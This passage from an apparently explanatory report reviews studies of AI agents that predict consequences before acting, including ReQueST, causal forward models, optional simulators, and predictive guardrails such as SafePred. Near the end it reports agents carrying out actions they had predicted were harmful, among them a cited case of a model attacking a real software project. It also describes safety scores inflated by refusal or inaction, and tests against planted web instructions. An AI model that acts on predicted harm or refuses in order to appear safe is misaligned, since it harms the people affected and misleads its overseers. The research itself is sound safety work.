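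A model can predict people's answers fairly accurately and still misjudge the effect of an intervention. Suppose people score 50 on average without the intervention and 52 with it. One model predicts 60 and 62, so it is wrong by 10 points about the answers but exactly right about the effect. Another predicts 50 and 56, which is much closer to the real answers but makes the effect three times its true size. The researchers also tried choosing the instructions that best matched people who had received no intervention, as someone might do before a new policy. This made the estimates of the effect worse.

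Vivalt's trials and the laboratory experiments avoid the problem because researchers chose the action and measured what it changed. They are therefore better evidence for the safety argument than the tournaments, even though machines look more impressive in the tournaments. Neither set of experiments was designed to include many dangerous actions.

### Which human limits machines can escape

People seem to base a physical judgment on a few rough mental simulations, and they can picture only one object moving at a time. A computer can simulate thousands of objects together and repeat the simulation a million times, so an accident with a one-in-100,000 chance would turn up about ten times.

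Software can also calculate motions that people can't picture, such as a gyroscope's. An AI system can use such software when its own learned model of physics is poor, so the failures of video models don't limit what an agent with these tools can predict.

A language model can also be trained on more trial reports and accident investigations than any one economist or engineer has read. It may therefore identify that an action new to its user resembles one that went wrong elsewhere.

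Running more simulations reduces only the error that comes from running too few. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its chance in the simulator is below about 3/n, so three million safe runs would put that chance below about one in a million. A perfect simulation of TeGenero's monkeys could have given three million safe results, because the cells that harmed the volunteers responded to the drug only in humans.

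Recorded experience has a similar weakness, because it mostly covers what people tried, noticed and chose to write down. A machine may have read about thousands of drugs without learning about an undiscovered difference between species.

Exact solvers help only if the agent chooses the right problem to solve. Some of the agents that Tu and colleagues tested ran detailed quantum-chemistry calculations and still ranked the experiments badly. In the failed runs that the researchers examined closely, the agents had typically calculated something easy to compute that didn't determine the result. Other agents began with a good ranking and then made it worse by relying on an assumption they never checked.

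The agents' skill at predicting one property of battery liquids did not extend to another. All 13 agents ranked ten liquids almost perfectly by how well they conduct electricity, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. When the agents ranked eight liquids from the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand before breaking down, the 12 that produced a usable ranking scored between −0.55 and 0.07, no better than guessing.

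## Tests of agents that predict before they act

Unlike the systems in those tests, an agent that acts on its predictions must decide when to make a prediction, interpret it correctly, and find a better action if the predicted outcome is bad. It can fail at any of these even when its predictions are accurate.

### Learning about danger from imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present ReQueST, a method that trains agents on people's judgments of behaviour imagined in a learned simulator. A person labels each moment of the imagined behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral, and a model learns from these labels. The agent generates more behaviour until the person is satisfied with the model's judgments.

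The agent chooses which imagined sequences of behaviour to show the person. It looks for sequences that several copies of the judging model score differently, and for ones unlike anything the person has already labelled. It also shows the person sequences that the model scores very highly, which can expose loopholes, and sequences that it scores very low, which let the person teach the model about danger without anyone being exposed to it.

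In a simple navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started close to the goal in training but close to the trap in the final test. Agents that learned only from places they had visited in training never found out about the trap and failed 75% of the time, while ReQueST's agent never entered it.

Reddy and colleagues designed this task to make the difference clear, since ReQueST could get labels for any point on the map, including points inside the trap. A program supplied the labels in place of a person. The simulators in these experiments also learned from random exploration, which could be dangerous in a real environment.

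Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the random exploration and the artificial labels with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours moving around a 3D arena, with instructions to go everywhere and try as many things as possible without falling off the edge. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

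The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. It predicted the results of 128 random sequences of 100 steps and chose the best sequence. It then took the first 50 steps of that sequence and planned again.

A standard reinforcement-learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it first fell off the edge more than 900 times. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors who slipped while recording. The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its attempts.

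Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version without any recordings of falls, and it was about as safe. Its simulator had learned nothing about falls, but the contractors had instructions to give the lowest possible score whenever the agent got close to the edge. The agent only had to predict that it was approaching an edge, because people had supplied the knowledge that edges are dangerous.

This method needs some visible warning before the harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where everything is fine until the robot lets go. The method also needs people who can recognise the danger and can already explore the environment safely, and there may be only a few such people for helicopter flight.

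ReQueST still needed some trials in the arena. The simulated images sometimes turned into a jumble of colours over long sequences, so the researchers couldn't rely on the simulator to test the finished agent. They also chose some of the judging model's settings by running agents in the arena, which they acknowledge would not be an option in the real world.

### Combinations of actions that nobody has tried

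Contractors had already made most of the movements that ReQueST's agent would need to predict. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to, can handle actions missing from its training data.

The tests took place in seven artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables, each influenced by some of the others. An action set a variable to a chosen value. The agent considered six possible actions, predicted the three steps after each, and rejected any that would push a "safety variable" over a limit. If it rejected all six, it did nothing. The models' training included only actions that set one variable, but some tests used actions that set two at once.

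Madapathi's causal model learned a separate rule for each variable and identified which other variables affected it. Suppose a heater and a valve both affect the temperature of a tank. A model that learned each effect separately can combine them to predict what happens if both change, while a model that treats the whole state as one block may have learned only what happens when one changes at a time.

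The score for excess violations was

(v − v₀)/(v₁ − v₀),

where v is how often the agent's choices broke the safety limit, v₀ is the rate for a planner with the true rules of the world, and v₁ is the rate for a planner that assumes actions change nothing. A lower score is better.

| Forward model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
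| Causal model of the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal model of learned internal variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Causal structure helped most clearly with the untried pairs, where the improvement was real but moderate. For example, if the planner with the true rules broke the limit 10% of the time and the planner that predicted no change broke it 30% of the time, a score of 0.18 would mean a rate of 13.6%, and 0.28 would mean 15.6%. With 10 variables and familiar actions, the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 could easily be chance.

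Causal structure hurt performance when the model had to learn its own internal variables. An instruction to set the third variable changed the model's third internal number, but nothing in training made that number represent the third variable. The model therefore predicted the effects of the wrong action. In the largest worlds, using it was barely safer than assuming that actions have no effect.

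These worlds suited the causal model because they worked the way it assumed. The new actions were also combinations of familiar parts, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can predict the effect of setting a variable that nobody has ever set.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the causal model reduced violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, a common type of neural network. Madapathi withdrew the claim after rerunning the experiments. In every run, the causal model had learned that no variable affected any other. It still scored well because every action in that test directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so the agent didn't have to foresee any indirect effects.

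The dangerous values in the old test were also higher than any in the training data, and the Transformer handled such values badly. When Madapathi moved them into the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The original safety score was almost no evidence of whether the agent could foresee consequences.

### Agents that can choose to use a simulator

ReQueST's planner consulted its simulator automatically, but an agent built on a language model may have to decide when to do so. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that could interpret images. At each turn, a model could either act or simulate an action first. The models navigated rooms, controlled a robot arm and played two puzzle games. In these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions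 were correct.

The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Attempts in which it chose to simulate | Success without a simulator | Success with an optional simulator | Success with compulsory simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
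| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

With an optional simulator, six of the nine models did worse by 4 to 8 percentage points, one did equally well and two improved slightly. All nine did worse when they had to simulate.

According to Qian and colleagues, agents often planned again and again without making progress. They also misread simulated outcomes. Many used the simulator to confirm a single idea instead of comparing several, so a plausible result could make them more confident in a bad plan. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the causes of most failures, and its main explanation matched a person's in about 82% of the 60 cases they checked.

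Besides misuse, some of the drop may have come from agents running out of turns. Each simulation seems to have used up one of the agent's 15 turns, and GPT-5-mini's average attempt lasted 7.2 turns without a simulator and 13.3 when it had to simulate.

Simulation helped GPT-5 in FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The model's success rate rose from 77% without a simulator to 89% when simulation was optional and 91% when it was compulsory. We would expect simulation to help in a game like this, because a single wrong move can end it.

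The models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine used it less than 1% of the time, and GPT-5 never did. Yet on one set of questions, GPT-5 answered better in 6.9% of cases when it had access to the generator, and worse in 6.5%. Those changes must have come from chance or from the different instructions, so similar counts for the other models are weak evidence that simulation itself helped or hurt.

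These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may use a simulator better. The results still show that an agent can have access to accurate predictions and not benefit from them.

### A favourable result for predictive guardrails

A predictive guardrail can remove the agent's choice about when to predict. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that use ordinary computer programs and websites. To illustrate delayed harm, they describe an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The project works, but other software that depended on the old version breaks, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system.

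SafePred checks each action before the agent takes it. A language model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and a list of safety rules. It describes the immediate effect and the likely longer-term effect in words, then names any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, SafePred blocks the action, explains the problem and tells the agent to revise its plan.

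Chen and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks. WASP tests whether agents obey malicious instructions that attackers plant in web pages. HarmonyGuard, an existing guardrail, judges actions by the current situation without predicting later effects.

| Safeguard | Followed the rules, OS-Harm | Completed the task, OS-Harm | Followed the rules, WASP | Completed the task, WASP |
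|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

This is the best evidence so far for predictive guardrails, because the agent became safer and completed more tasks. But the largest gains were on WASP, where the danger is an instruction already on the screen, so the guardrail didn't have to predict far ahead. When Chen and colleagues had the guardrails label individual actions in recorded WASP attempts as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's advantage in completing tasks therefore probably came more from its feedback and revised plans than from better detection of danger.

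The OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks are a better test of foresight. On these, SafePred raised the share of attempts that followed the rules from 93.2% to 100%. The percentages imply 44 such tasks, so the improvement was three tasks. Without the longer-term predictions, the rate fell back to 93.1%, which suggests that they helped, although three tasks are weak evidence. The paper also gives a 35% completion rate for these tasks, but its other figures imply about 25%.

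### Giving advice or blocking actions

Zhao and colleagues tested guardrails based partly on SafePred, using four newer models as agents. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent received no predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked the agent's proposed actions and blocked any it rated too risky, so the agent had to propose something else.

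The agents worked in two simulated environments. The table covers digital office work, where rules limited which tools and files the agents could use and what information they could share. Both scores are out of 100.

| Agent | Safety and completion without predictions | Safety and completion with optional advice | Safety and completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 and 83.6 | 73.4 and 84.4 | 85.1 and 82.4 |
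| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 and 88.1 | 70.1 and 88.2 | 72.2 and 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 and 85.7 | 62.5 and 84.2 | 74.5 and 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 and 89.8 | 75.1 and 83.3 | 78.3 and 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety by 3 to 10 points for all four agents. It lowered task completion by several points for GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra but made little difference to the other two. Optional advice had no consistent effect.

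Results on the household tasks were less encouraging. The agents usually completed the tasks, but without predictions they both completed the task and passed the safety checks in only 20% to 28% of attempts. Blocking raised this rate from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but lowered it for the other three, with the largest drop, from 28% to 21%, for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Agents that could choose whether to ask for advice did so in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and at most 16% of the household tasks, where GPT-5.6-Terra never asked. After receiving advice in the office tasks, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became a safe one was only 0% to 20%.

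Agents with a blocking guardrail processed about six times as much text per office task as agents without one, and about three times as much per household task.

### Predicting harm several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models' predictions on recordings of agents at work. They gave each model the situation up to a certain point and the agent's next action. The model then predicted whether that action and each later one would break a rule, up to six actions in the office tasks and three in the household tasks.

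Several models had much lower risk recall (the share of harmful actions they flagged) for later actions than for the next one, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, had fairly stable recall in the office tasks when it judged later actions directly, and some models' recall in the household tasks recovered at the last step.

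Some models had better recall when the researchers gave them the exact rules for the task. A model can correctly predict that an agent will publish a report but fail to flag this as harmful because it has no information that the report is confidential. Having the models predict each intermediate step was not consistently better than asking them directly about a later step.

The drop in recall partly reflects how the test worked. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, and then publishes a version that contains private details. Reading the report doesn't cause the harm, so before the agent reads it, a predictor can flag the third action only by guessing that the agent will later publish those details.

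So the test measures how well models predict both an agent's later choices and the effects of its actions. An early warning is useful whichever kind of prediction it relies on, but a model with low recall at the third step might still be good at predicting what a particular action would cause, and fail only to predict which actions the agent will choose.

### Why inaction can look like foresight

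Zhao and colleagues also altered the guardrail's feedback to see how much its content mattered. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks.

| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal risk judgment with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |
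| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Reversing the predictions produced the highest safety score, even though the guardrail then allowed actions predicted to be risky and blocked those predicted to be safe. The other two agents in this test showed the same pattern. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for task completion.

This odd result comes from the scoring. An agent loses safety points only when it breaks a rule, so an agent that does nothing gets a full safety score. Most steps in a task are harmless, and the reversed guardrail blocks most of those.

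Suppose a normal guardrail allows 95% of harmless actions, so the reversed one allows only 5%. An agent has to take two harmless actions, opening a report and editing it, before it can publish the private details. If a block ends the attempt, the agent will reach the publishing step only once in 400 attempts (0.05 × 0.05), though the reversed guardrail might then let it publish.

Inaction also explains one of Chen and colleagues' results. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, agents given a few sentences of general safety advice followed the rules every time, matching SafePred, but completed only 2.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% without the advice.

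A better measure is how often the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. SafePred raised this from 22% to 34% on OS-Harm and from 51% to 96% on WASP. But this measure counts a correct refusal as a failure when a task has no safe solution. Madapathi allowed for such cases by making a quarter of the test episodes impossible to complete safely. In the 10-variable worlds, the agent with the best causal model reached its goal in 73% of episodes, close to the maximum of 75%, so it wasn't staying safe just by refusing to act.

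When the explanations were irrelevant, the guardrail still blocked actions according to the original risk judgment, so the prediction still affected what the agent could do. This makes the higher safety score harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that agents can become safer without using the information in a prediction. It is clearer that the agent completed less of its work when it received no useful explanation of what was wrong.

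Trying each action in a separate copy of the environment gave the guardrail real evidence of the action's immediate effect. This made Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash no safer than ordinary predictions did, but it raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved its task completion. Inaccurate predictions may therefore have limited Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety. The main problem for the other two agents may have been something else, such as harm that builds up over several actions that each look acceptable alone.

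### Foreseeing harm and causing it anyway

Agents can treat a favorable prediction as permission to act. In one of Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, an agent was about to file a compliance report and asked for a prediction first because filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violations, and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the evaluation recorded a breach of a rule about access to other cases.

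An agent may also correctly predict that an action would be harmful and still take it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a model often called an attack on a real software project harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried it out during a test.

In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail predicted the danger, blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it again proposed pouring the water.

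This time, the predictor gave the action a risk score of 0.45. Its output mentioned that the strip was still live, but described pouring as essential to the task and the hazard as manageable with careful technique. Because the score was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, the guardrail let the agent pour, and the attempt failed its safety check.
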